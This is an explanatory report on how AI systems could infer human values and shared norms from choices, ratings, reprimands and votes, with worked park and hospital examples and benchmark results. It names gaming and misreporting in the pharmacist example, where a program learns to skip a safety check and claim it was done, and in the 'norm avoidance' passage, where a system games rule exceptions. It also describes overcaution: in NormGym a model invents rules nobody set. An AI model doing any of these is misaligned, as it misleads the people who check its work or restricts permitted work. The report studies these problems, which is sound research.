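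Verdicts also don't show how sure the juror is of her values. If she is torn between two moral views, one with a threshold of 80% and the other 98%, she might settle on 89%. The observer would see that she treats wrongful convictions as about eight times as bad as wrongful acquittals, but would have no sign that she doubts this.

Even so, an observer can use the method to estimate a separate threshold for each group of defendants and compare them. Suppose a juror convicts locals when she is at least 80% sure of their guilt, but foreigners when she is at least 70% sure. She treats a wrongful conviction as four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal if the defendant is local, but only 2.3 times as bad if the defendant is foreign. Conviction rates can't show this reliably, because the evidence may be stronger in one group's cases. The method might also measure the benefit of the doubt that Balagopalan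 and colleagues think people give when they judge violations, provided there is a correct answer about whether each violation took place.

The hospital can't use this method directly on the choice between X and Y, because no later fact will show whom the judges should have chosen. It could use the method for related medical decisions. For example, if doctors start a treatment whenever a patient has at least a 20% chance of getting worse without it, they count a missed deterioration as four times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

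### When evaluators misunderstand what they rate

People who rate an AI system's work may be wrong about what the system did. Suppose a program drafts prescriptions for a hospital and a pharmacist rates them out of ten. For one draft, the program skips the check for dangerous drug interactions but writes that it found none. For another, it does the check but doesn't mention it. The drafts are otherwise equally good. The pharmacist gives the first a 9 and the second a 4.

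If the designer assumes that the pharmacist was rating what the program actually did, she seems to dislike safety checks, and a program trained on her ratings would learn to skip the check and claim to have done it. But the pharmacist believed the first draft was checked and the second wasn't. A designer who knows this can infer from the same ratings that she considers a check worth five points.

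A simple model makes this reading systematic. Suppose the pharmacist's rating adds up the features she believes a draft has, each multiplied by how much she values it:

rating = *v*₁*b*₁ + *v*₂*b*₂ + …

Here *b*₁ might be 1 if she believes that the program did the check and 0 if not, and *v*₁ is the value she puts on a check. The designer uses her ratings and beliefs to estimate the values, then applies those values to what the program really did:

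value = *v*₁*f*₁ + *v*₂*f*₂ + …

where *f*₁ is 1 only if there was a check. The program no longer gains anything by misleading her, as long as the model of her beliefs is right.

The ratings may still leave her values ambiguous. If she thinks that the program always checks tidy drafts and never checks untidy ones, then *b*₁ and *b*₂ are always equal, and the designer can infer only the sum of the two values from her ratings. If the sum is 6 and she dislikes neither the check nor tidiness, a tidy draft without a check could be worth anything from 0, if she cares only about the check, to 6, if she cares only about tidiness. More ratings of the same kind won't settle this. The designer would have to change her beliefs in at least one case, for example by showing her a log of the program leaving a tidy draft unchecked.

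A designer who doesn't know exactly how a person thinks can instead use a longer list of features, if it can express everything the person believes and cares about, though each extra feature takes more evidence to learn. The designer could look for such features inside a large language model, which may represent both what happened and what a person would think had happened.

If a system that models the pharmacist's beliefs can attribute any false belief to her, it can dismiss any low rating as a misunderstanding. Before discounting a rating, the hospital should show her the relevant facts and ask her to rate the draft again. If she still gives it a 9 after learning that the program skipped the check, her false belief wasn't the reason for the rating.

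### Letting people correct how a system reads them

The methods above fix in advance how a system interprets people. Demski (2020), in *Learning Normativity*, proposes letting people correct that interpretation too. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense of what people "should" do. He thinks norms come from complex negotiation between people, so they need not maximise anyone's values. He also thinks a system can't learn them just by copying behaviour.

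His main example is language. Children hear many errors but learn to tell most of them from correct usage, whereas a program trained only to imitate text will also imitate its typing errors. Native speakers usually recognise a mistake when they hear one, but they can't state all the rules of grammar, and the rules they can state have exceptions. Common usage, people's corrections and textbook rules are all good evidence of correct usage, but none of them defines it. A learner can therefore become better than its teachers, for example by avoiding their spelling mistakes.

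It follows that no feedback is a gold standard, meaning a source that a designer treats as true by definition. Demski considers how a system could learn from evidence it doesn't fully trust. In a Jeffrey update, the person giving feedback supplies the probability that the system should end up with, such as 80%. With virtual evidence, they supply only the strength of the evidence. If an answer counts as four to one in favour of X, a system that started at 50% moves to 80%, and a second such answer moves it to 94%. Enough contrary answers would bring it back down.

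These methods let a system treat an answer as unreliable, but not reinterpret it. People who call a plan "weird" usually mean that it is unusual, but sometimes that it is bad. People who say they don't understand an argument may mean that they reject it. Someone's feedback may also be less reliable just before lunch. Demski wants a system to keep several interpretations of each piece of feedback and revise them as it learns more about people. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021), he adds that this could let a system account for people's systematic biases, which it couldn't do just by being less certain of their feedback.

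The system would then need a way to learn which interpretations are good, and that method could also be wrong. Demski proposes letting people correct the system at every level, including what it values, how it learns values and how it learns to learn them. Nobody could give separate feedback at endless levels, so feedback at one level has to carry over to others. A preference for simple explanations is useful at most levels, but he accepts, based on Armstrong's work, that it isn't enough.

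Demski also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reached an answer, even if they can't fault the answer itself. Ordinary Bayesian learning handles this badly. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 40% to one harmful way of reasoning, 30% to a similar one and 30% to a harmless one. If a person rules out the first, the other two each rise to 50% when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The system becomes more confident in the similar way of reasoning, but Demski wants it to generalise from the criticism and become less confident.

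Demski sketches a design called recursive quantilizers, in which cautious optimisers choose one another's goals, and describes several ways it fails. The most significant, he thinks, is that it can't reinterpret feedback. Someone has to translate each correction into a change to the system, and that translation stays fixed whatever the system later learns about people. Harmful parts present at the start could also choose harmless-looking but flawed successors and then disappear, leaving people with nothing to criticise. The design would also take a great deal of computation. Even a better design would face other obstacles. People can't judge reasoning they can't see, the system must begin with a fairly benign reading of their feedback, and testing a harmful way of reasoning may involve running it. Demski later discussed how a system should update when its hypotheses also evaluate one another,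 and wrote that how it should all work "seems quite unclear".

One objection is that the people giving feedback may judge poorly at high levels of abstraction, where they can miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. For example, the hospital might ask its staff whether to give less weight to answers from tired judges, and most might say yes without thinking of the night nurses, who are always tired and often know the patients best. Sharing lessons between levels would then spread the error as easily as good advice.

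A system probably doesn't need to learn at every level, either. An interpretation can be good enough without being correct in every detail, and the logistic formula may work as well as it does mainly because it treats every choice as uncertain evidence. The hospital could take the more modest step of showing the surgeon how the program has interpreted her choices. She would presumably ask the program to ignore the order of the files. If she asked it to keep favouring the young, the hospital would know that she stands by the preference, but would still have to decide whether the preference is a mistake.

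## Inferring shared rules from conduct and punishment

The surgeon who asks the program to keep favouring the young may be expressing her own view or obeying a rule that her colleagues expect her to follow. Her choices would look the same either way. Norm inference, unlike preference inference, aims to identify a rule that binds everyone in a group, so one person's behaviour is evidence about what the others must do. It also uses a broader range of evidence, including people obeying a rule against their own interests, people breaking it, the disapproval that follows, and what people say. Demski argues that behaviour alone doesn't settle what the norm is, because a rule can still hold even when people often break it.

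### A lawn that people walk round

Suppose a visitor to a park wants to know whether she may walk across a lawn. Few parks forbid it, so she starts with a probability of 0.1 that this one does. She guesses that 60% of people would cross if there were no rule, because it is the shortest route, and that 5% would cross even if there were one. She then watches five people walk around the lawn.

Each of them had a 95% chance of walking round if there is a rule and a 40% chance if there isn't. If they decided independently, the five together favour a rule by a factor of

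(0.95 / 0.40)⁵ ≈ 76.

The odds of a rule were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 76 makes them about 8.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.89.

This evidence is stronger when walking round is more inconvenient. If 90% of people running for a bus would cross when there is no rule, seeing one runner go round multiplies the odds that there is a rule by 9.5. If only 10% of people out for a stroll would cross when there is no rule, seeing one stroller go round multiplies the odds by 1.06, and it would take more than 40 strollers to provide as much evidence as one runner.

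The grass may also be muddy. If mud puts off 95% of people too, five people walking round it is equally likely under either explanation, and watching another hundred people wouldn't help the visitor tell mud from a rule. Suppose the visitor starts with a probability of 0.1 for a rule, 0.2 for mud and 0.7 for neither. After five people walk round, mud is still twice as likely as a rule.

A reprimand can distinguish the two. Suppose that when there is a rule, someone notices 70% of breaches and objects to 70% of those, and that people shout at 2% of walkers for unrelated reasons. Someone who crosses then has about a 50% chance of being shouted at if there is a rule and a 2% chance if there isn't.

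| What the visitor has seen | Rule | Mud | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Five people walk round | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| A sixth crosses and someone shouts | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| A sixth crosses and nobody objects | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Silence is evidence against a rule, but the visitor could easily give it too much weight. If people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations, as Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, they will let many small breaches pass. She also can't tell from the shout what the rule is. The park might forbid walking on any grass, walking on this lawn until new seed has grown, or wearing boots on it. She would need to see other people cross in other circumstances to find out.

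### Weighing many candidate rules

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2009) addressed much the same problem in *Internal agent architecture for norm identification*, which described a program that infers the norm for using a park without anyone stating it. Early methods usually needed either frequent punishments or people who rarely broke rules. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) aimed to handle the more realistic cases where neither condition holds.

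Their program observes others moving around a map. It considers simple candidate rules, such as "never enter this place" or "after leaving A, go straight to B". It needs a known or estimated set of routes that a person could take to a given goal. For each candidate, it tracks the odds that the candidate is a norm compared with there being no norms at all. It updates those odds twice for every journey, once for the route the person chose and once for any reprimands along the way. As in the park, the program allows for breaches that nobody notices, breaches that people notice but ignore, and reprimands unrelated to a norm.

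The program uses odds because the candidate norms can overlap. If only two roads lead to the market, "don't take the left road" and "take the right road" predict the same journeys, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. Cranefield and colleagues report that the program could comply with norms after relatively few observations and that it outperformed earlier methods.

The program tests each rule as though no others existed, even if a society has several. It also gives every candidate rule the same arbitrary starting odds. These odds don't affect which rule ranks highest, but they do affect whether the program concludes that there is any rule. If the park visitor had started with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, seeing the same five walkers would have raised it to 0.43, and she might reasonably have crossed.

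### Groups that learn from one another

The people the visitor watches may also be trying to work out the rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan studied this in a simulated orchard, where apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. One possible norm requires agents with the role of cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. Another requires agents to pay the cleaner within 30 steps.

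Each agent assumes the others already know the norms and mostly follow them while pursuing their own interests. This spares it the much harder task of working out what every other agent believes about the norms. The agents learned norms with orders of magnitude less experience than programs that learn from punishment by trial and error. Norms also survived when newcomers gradually replaced experienced agents, and groups whose members began with different beliefs could settle on a shared set.

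An agent also has to act while it is still unsure. One approach is to obey any norm whose probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the visitor who puts the probability of a rule at 0.89 would always walk round. Another approach is to draw a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obey that set for a while, and then draw again. About 11% of the time, the visitor would then act as if the rule didn't exist. She would break real rules more often this way, but she could also discover that a supposed rule doesn't exist.

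People who assume that everyone else knows the norms can infer a rule that doesn't exist. Suppose the park has no rule, and visitors start walking round once they think a rule is more likely than not. A visitor who initially gives a rule a probability of 0.1 will raise it to 0.60 after seeing three people walk round. The first three people will all walk round by chance 6.4% of the time (0.4³). When that happens, nearly all the visitors who have watched them will walk round too, and each new visitor will take this as further evidence of a rule, though none of them knows the park's rules.

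Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define a norm by how often people comply, so under their definition this mistaken belief becomes true when people act on it. That is useful when any shared rule will do, such as which side of a path to walk on, but here it only makes everyone's walk longer. The rule also isn't a norm in the fuller sense, because nobody would disapprove of someone who crossed.

### Treating rules as constraints

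If people in a park avoid the lawn, inverse reinforcement learning explains their behaviour by assigning the lawn a low reward. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) argue that a simple reward combined with strict constraints often describes behaviour more concisely. Here, the reward would be for crossing the park quickly, and the constraint would be that the lawn is off limits.

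Their method builds on the maximum-entropy model, which divides the probability among the available routes according to their total reward. If a constraint removes a route nobody took, the routes people did take become more probable. For example, if the five walkers can only cross the lawn or walk round it, banning the lawn raises each one's probability of walking round from 40% to 100%, which makes their observed behaviour about 98 times as likely. As *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the program starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the likelihood of the observed behaviour.

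Without some limit, the program would ban every place that nobody happened to visit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one remedy, subtracting a penalty that grows with the number of constraints. The method also assumes that the people it learns from never break the constraints, so a single person crossing the lawn would completely rule out a ban. The park visitor, by contrast, allowed for a few offenders.

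Different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so constraint inference methods generally take the rewards as known, according to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An observer using such a method in the park would already have to know how much people dislike muddy shoes.

One of Scobee and Sastry's own tests shows a further limit. They used recordings of people walking round an obstacle. The method finds places where people don't go, but it doesn't identify whether an obstacle, a rule or something else keeps them away. This may be enough for a robot that only has to stay out of the way. But if someone collapses on the far side of the lawn, the robot has to distinguish a wall from a rule, because it could break the rule to reach them.

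Rules usually have exceptions like this one, and a system has to learn those too. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, presents an algorithm for extracting the reasons a norm does or doesn't apply in a particular situation. He also warns that a system may game norms, which he calls norm avoidance. For example, if the park lets people onto the grass to fetch a ball, a system might throw one there so that it is allowed to cross.

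### Learning from what people say

The visitor could ask someone about the lawn, but people can be vague or insincere. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) gives the example of a visitor to an island whose inhabitants, the Flarps, may or may not require shoes in public. In the library, a Flarp called Karli says that you don't have to wear them. Later, a barista called Demarcus, under pressure from his boss, yells at someone to put their shoes on.

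A visitor can infer from Karli's remark that shoes are either optional or forbidden, but not which. A Bayesian visitor would need a prior probability for each possibility, and Olson argues that she has no good way to get one, because she can't observe what people believe. She could assign them equal probabilities, but he thinks she would then be claiming more knowledge than she has. He also objects that ordinary probabilities must add up to 1. If her evidence gives a probability of one third that the Flarps require shoes, she must assign two thirds to their not requiring them, even if she has no evidence for that.

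Olson uses belief functions instead, which let her assign support to a set of answers without dividing it among them. Suppose she is 90% confident that Karli spoke sincerely. She puts 0.9 on "optional or forbidden" and the remaining 0.1 on "required, optional or forbidden", which means she doesn't know. Demarcus was under pressure, so she puts only 0.3 on "required" and 0.7 on not knowing. She then multiplies the numbers for each combination.

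| | Demarcus: required (0.3) | Demarcus: don't know (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Karli: not required (0.9) | Contradiction, 0.27 | Not required, 0.63 |
| Karli: don't know (0.1) | Required, 0.03 | Don't know, 0.07 |

She discards the contradiction and divides the other results by 0.73 so that they add up to 1. This leaves 0.86 for "not required", 0.04 for "required" and 0.10 for not knowing. Her support for "not required" is therefore at least 0.86, and would rise to 0.96 if all of the 0.10 turned out to favour it.

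A Bayesian can get a similar answer. Suppose she gives the three possibilities equal priors, and treats Karli's remark as ten times as likely if the Flarps don't require shoes and Demarcus's as 1.4 times as likely if they do. Her probability for "not required" is then 0.93, which is inside Olson's range. The range is still useful because it shows how much of the answer rests on evidence and how much on ignorance.

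The theory is weaker in explaining where the 0.9 comes from. Olson suggests that listeners estimate a speaker's sincerity by asking how often they would say what they really think in the same situation. People may well do this, but an AI system has no comparable experience of being scolded by a boss. The theory also treats one member's belief as evidence of the group's belief, though Karli may be the only Flarp who thinks shoes are unnecessary. If the visitor trusted Karli completely, Demarcus's remark would not affect the result, so Olson requires listeners to doubt every speaker at least a little.

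### Language models in an unfamiliar community

Li and colleagues built NormGym to test whether language models can learn a rule that they couldn't have known in advance. A model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café or a library, alongside scripted characters who follow a hidden rule. All 50 rules are invented. One allows people to leave only by the left door, another lets them move only on even-numbered turns, and a third makes them queue in a zigzag. Anyone can break the rule, but a red X immediately marks those who do.

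The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and at each step it writes down what it thinks the rule is. It then carries out new tasks without revising that description. It succeeds only if it completes the task without breaking the rule. The researchers arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the rule. These are the success rates, in per cent, in the place where the newcomer learned the rule.

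| | Where people may go | How they may move | How they queue | Who gets shared space | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human result | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 |

Four smaller models succeeded in at most 3.3% of tests. The human figures are the best result for each rule. Fifty people each tried two of 25 rules, so about four people attempted each one. The figures show that people can learn the rules, but not how much a typical person would outperform the models. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's results with and without the rule stated is more informative. Its success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was learning rules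 rather than following them.

The models' descriptions of the rule improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that nobody could move within six squares of a character from another social group. Every breach in NormGym brings a red X, so a single unpunished move of this kind was enough to refute that conclusion. The model then saw others make 173 such moves without a reprimand, but it kept the same description until it received a reprimand itself.

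The experiment's design may explain part of this. The written prompt highlighted the newcomer's own reprimands, and the newcomer's memory recorded them, while other characters' reprimands appeared as marks in the image. But the prompt also gave the other characters' locations, so the models had the information they needed to learn from compliance. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or on a combination of watching others and learning from their own mistakes.

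The stronger models also tended to invent extra rules. In Claude Opus 5's final descriptions, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the real rule. For example, it correctly worked out how to queue but added that people must keep out of areas around the queue and the doors.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better at telling rules from habits. The researchers took eight rules that it had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted characters an unrelated habit, such as leaving by the same door. The model still scored 100% on six of the rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. This is more encouraging than Wynn and colleagues' result, but it covers only rules that the model had already shown it could learn.

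Training a small model both to choose permitted moves and to judge other characters' moves raised its success rate on new rules from zero to 13.7%. But the model still hardly changed its description of a rule after watching others. Rules would probably be harder to infer in real communities, because people don't always reprimand a breach and the rules change.

A system that learns mainly from its own violations has to break rules to learn them. In NormGym, it gets a red X for each lesson. In a hospital, such a system might make a critically ill patient wait before learning that doctors never let waiting time outweigh urgency.

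## Whether disagreement among judges measures uncertainty about values

If none of the hospital's norms decides between X and Y, it has only the vote of 70 to 30. A designer who wants the system to be suitably unsure might then give it a credence of 0.7 that X should have the treatment. This treats the share of votes for X as a degree of belief about what is right, and whether that makes sense depends partly on why the judges split.

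### Three groups of judges with the same vote

Suppose the hospital could have drawn its 100 judges from any of three groups, each of which would have chosen X by 70 to 30.

In a divided group, 70 judges are certain that X should have the treatment and 30 are certain that Y should. The judges disagree only about how much youth and waiting matter.

In a wavering group, the judges don't disagree with one another. Each finds the case so close that they pick X 70% of the time and Y the other 30%, depending on their mood.

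In a misinformed group, all the judges think the treatment should go to whoever would gain more years of life from it, but 70 believe that person is X and 30 believe it is Y. These judges have no uncertainty about values, and a specialist's forecast could settle their disagreement.

The hospital could tell the groups apart by collecting more data.

| What the hospital does | Divided | Wavering | Misinformed |
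|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the same people again | All repeat their answers | About 42 change their answers | All repeat their answers |
| Asks how sure they are | Certain | Unsure | Sure of the principle, perhaps not of the forecast |
| Asks for their reasons | They weigh youth and waiting differently | They see a close case | They expect different medical results |
| Gives everyone the specialist's forecast | Still 70 to 30 | Still about 70 to 30 | 100 to 0 for one of the patients |

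The 42% is the chance that a wavering judge, choosing twice, picks X once and Y once in either order (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

Disagreement in a real group can come both from stable differences between people and from individuals wavering. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' kidney cases, answers split about 63 to 37, but people gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. If everyone had been wavering in the same way, that figure would have been only about two-thirds. Most of the split therefore came from stable differences between people, although repeating the question alone can't show whether they differed about values or facts.

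Asking the judges again can also fail to reveal their doubt. Suppose all 100 judges had a credence of 0.7 that X should have the treatment, and each chose the patient they thought more likely to be the right one. The vote would be 100 to 0, both now and a week later. The share of votes for X therefore need not match the judges' credence, so the hospital has to ask them how sure they are.

### Predicting how far people will disagree

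A learned judge's probabilities can reflect its own uncertainty as well as disagreement among people. The Allen Institute for AI's *Norms*, a web page that demonstrates a model of moral verdicts, gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.72 to the verdict that someone was in the wrong. This may be a prediction that 72% of people would blame that person, or a 72% probability that everyone would.

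In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) tried to separate the two. They collected 32,766 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had posted 626,714 verdicts on these stories, blaming the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asking for more information. In one story, the author shut the door on an insurance salesman before he could speak, and all seven people who gave a verdict sided with the author.

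Most models that classify text end with a step that produces one probability for each verdict. Lourie and colleagues replaced this with a step that produces a positive number, α, for each verdict. The predicted share of people who would give verdict *j* is

α*ⱼ* / (α₁ + α₂ + …).

The total of the αs measures how certain the model's prediction is. If the αs for X and Y are 70 and 30, the model predicts that 70% of people would choose X, with a 95% chance that the true share is between 61% and 79%. People are then very likely to disagree. If the αs are 0.7 and 0.3, the average prediction is still 70%, but the model gives a 43% chance that more than 90% of people would choose X and an 8% chance that fewer than 10% would. In that case people may well agree, but it is uncertain whether they would agree on X or Y.

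The model learns these numbers from the full count of votes on each story, whereas many earlier models learned only from the majority verdict. Given a two-sentence story by someone who always forgets to text friends back, the model on the Allen Institute's page produces 1.15 for blaming the author, 0.92 for blaming the other person and smaller numbers for the remaining verdicts. The numbers add up to 2.9, so the model predicts that 40% of people will blame the author, but this prediction is only about as certain as one based on three votes.

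The researchers also built an easier test from 10,000 pairs of short descriptions, each judged by at least five paid workers. For example, all five thought that telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The table shows the results of both tests as the typical probability that a forecast gave to the verdicts people reached. RoBERTa is a language model from 2019.

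| Test | Equal guesses | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with the new step | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in the wrong in a story | 20% | 35% | 36% | 48% |
| Which of two actions is worse | 50% | 56% | 57% | 61% |

The best possible figures are well below 100% because someone who knew exactly how people would split on each story still couldn't know how any one person would vote. Lourie and colleagues estimated these figures from the votes, using a method that was off by about 1% or less on this kind of score in simulations.

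The new step helped only slightly. The ordinary step did about as well when it was trained on the share of votes for each verdict, so the gain probably came from using all the votes. The scores also depend only on the predicted average share, so they don't test whether the new step accurately estimates the model's uncertainty about its own prediction, as it was supposed to. Current language models are far more capable than RoBERTa and would presumably predict the shares better.

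Even a perfect version of the model would not solve the hospital's problem. The model can estimate how people split and how uncertain that estimate is, but neither number is the probability that the majority is right. Each voter judged a story only once, so the votes can't be used to tell a divided group from a wavering or misinformed one, except that 2.1% of verdicts were requests for more information. The votes also come from one online community, and Lourie and colleagues warn that its norms may not suit another.

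### How people respond to disagreement

If a split vote is a reason for doubt, we might expect people to become less sure when they learn of one. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, tested this with 135 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and 54,827 verdicts. They classified each verdict by whether it found the post's author at fault, and used a language model to rate how certain each comment sounded.

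When one side had more than about 70% of the verdicts, it usually also sounded more certain. When the split was closer, either side could sound more certain. In one dilemma, for example, 48% of people blame the author and 88% of them are certain, while 52% don't blame the author and 65% of them are certain. If a designer counted only the people who were certain, the majority would change sides, with 56% blaming the author.

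In the experiment, 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Before judging a dilemma again, they saw how the forum had split, how certain each side had sounded, both, or neither. People who saw neither chose a topic label for the dilemma instead. The researchers counted a judgement as weaker if the person changed their verdict or became less confident, and as stronger if the person kept the verdict and became more confident. They calculated the rate of stronger judgements only for people who started below the top of the confidence scale.

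| What people saw | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side sounded | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the forum had split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The first row also tests whether people waver. Few became less sure or switched sides when they judged the same dilemma again a few minutes later, although some may have repeated their first answer from memory.

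Among people who saw only the split, 27.3% of those in the minority weakened their judgements, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority. One person wrote that an almost even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way". Another wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions."

When people saw both kinds of information, they were less likely to weaken their judgement if their own side sounded certain, but the other side's certainty had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority stand by a good judgement or protect a mistaken one from correction, and that neither popularity nor certainty shows which judgement is right. The experiment doesn't show whether people changed their answers because they took the split as evidence or because they didn't want to be the odd one out.

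If the hospital shows its judges a running total, later votes will partly reflect earlier ones, and the final split will contain less information than it seems to. The hospital should therefore collect everyone's answers before showing any totals.

### Reasons to treat a share as a credence

Anyone can check a predicted share. If the system predicts that 70% of judges will choose X and only half of the next 100 do, the prediction was poor. Nobody can run a similar check on a credence of 0.7 in utilitarianism. People can also judge a case without holding any moral theory, so a designer who uses shares doesn't need a list of theories, which might leave out the right one.

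But the check only concerns what people will choose, not whether they are right. The share of judges who choose an option also doesn't measure how much would be lost if the majority were wrong.

Another argument for using shares starts from disagreement between peers. Suppose a doctor thinks X should have the treatment, and a colleague who is just as careful and well informed thinks Y should. Unless the doctor has reason to think the colleague made the mistake, she should become less sure of her own view. The same reasoning seems to apply when 100 judges disagree.

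If 70 of the 100 judges favour X, the doctor should have a credence of 0.7 in X only on the strange assumption that one judge is always right and she has no idea which. She should then give each judge a 1% chance of being that person. Treating people as peers normally means assuming that each is fairly reliable and none is perfect, and on that assumption the same vote leads to a very different credence.

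### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 when a majority is likely to be right. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each judge has the same probability *p* of choosing it. If *p* is above one half and the judges' errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger odd-numbered group than in a smaller one. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%.

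List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, gives a formula for how likely the majority is to be right once the votes are in. If *r* is the probability of the majority's answer before the vote and *m* is the number of votes by which it won, the probability afterwards is

*r* *pᵐ* / (*r* *pᵐ* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*ᵐ*).

X won by 40 votes. If the hospital started with no opinion (*r* = 0.5) and each judge is right just 55% of the time, the probability that X should have the treatment is 0.9997. If only ten judges had voted and split 7 to 3, X's share would still be 70%, but the margin would be four and the probability would be 0.69. To get a credence of 0.7 from the vote of 100, the hospital would have to assume that its judges are right only about 50.5% of the time.

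The margin of a vote can matter more than the majority's share. In List's example, a vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a unanimous vote of 12, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

These results depend on assumptions that are hard to defend for moral questions. The theorem assumes that one answer is correct regardless of how people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that this doesn't require moral truths that exist apart from human attitudes. A standard the society had already settled on would be enough. But if nothing makes either X or Y the right choice, there is no correct answer for the hospital to assign credence to.

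The judges must also be better than chance, and the votes can't show that they are. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, a 40-vote majority for X makes it almost certain that Y should have the treatment. The hospital has no independent way to check whether X or Y is the right choice, so it has to assume that its judges are competent, much as it had to assume that β is positive. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat every level of competence as equally likely at first, then revise this after seeing the vote. They find that the result then depends on the size of the group as well as the margin.

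A shared bias can make a large majority worthless as evidence. Suppose sympathy for the young leads each judge to choose X 75% of the time when X should have the treatment and 65% of the time when Y should. A vote of 70 to 30 for X is halfway between the results the hospital would expect in the two cases. If the hospital's credence that X should have the treatment was 0.5 before the vote, it would be 0.48 afterwards.

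The assumption of independence also fails for ordinary reasons. Secret voting stops judges from copying one another, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, their votes will still be linked if they share influences such as language, concepts or evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is normal in courtrooms. It is also true of the hospital, where all 100 judges read the same description of X and Y. If the description leaves out something important, adding more judges will not make up for it.

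Shared upbringing works the same way. Suppose all the judges grew up hearing that the young should come first. The hospital thinks there is a 60% chance that people with this upbringing are right more often than not about cases like this one, and a 40% chance that they are wrong more often than not, by the same margin. As the hospital adds judges with the same upbringing, the majority's chance of being right approaches 60% but never exceeds it, because the extra votes only measure the effect of the upbringing more precisely. The hospital would learn more from judges who grew up with other ideas, especially if they reached the same verdict.

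Taking every common influence into account might restore independence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that some of those influences will be misleading, and judges subject to them will do worse than chance. Realistic cases therefore seldom satisfy both of Condorcet's main assumptions.

### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Even a vote of 100 to 0 can leave room for doubt, so the share of judges who approve of an act should not be treated as the credence that the act is right. People have often agreed on moral views that most people now reject. For example, most free citizens of ancient Athens probably thought it acceptable to own slaves. A learned judge trained on their verdicts would have predicted overwhelming approval of slavery. It would have scored very well, because most other citizens would have approved too. It could have represented doubts that some citizens had, but not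 doubts that hardly anyone had yet raised.

Philosophers have argued that shared error may go much deeper. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the argument with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

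According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our moral attitudes regardless of whether they were true, by favouring those that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. The philosopher Sharon Street sees no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped them do either, so she argues that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the attitudes we inherited matched those truths. Joyce argues that our moral sense evolved because it promoted cooperation, and that we can explain our values without supposing that any of them are true.

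Nearly everyone believes that parents should put their own children first, but ancestors who felt this way would have left more descendants whether or not the belief was true. If people would have agreed in either case, their agreement is no evidence that the belief is true. Evolution has also influenced every human judge, so the hospital can't avoid this shared influence by recruiting people with different upbringings.

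Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial. Some philosophers object that the same reasoning would undermine many beliefs we have no good reason to give up. Versions that target all moral views are arguably the least plausible. Others target only particular views, such as the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that humans matter more than other animals.

Another response, which Street herself favours, is that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about etiquette, because our attitudes determine what good manners are. Dale and Saad reply that this view may not protect every belief. If what is right depends on what people would accept after fully informed reflection, then a belief they would drop once they learned how it evolved is mistaken.

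A debunking argument can matter even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a unanimous vote would justify a credence of 0.98 if the argument fails, but only 0.5 if it succeeds. A designer who thinks the argument has a 20% chance of succeeding should have a credence of 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is about 0.88.

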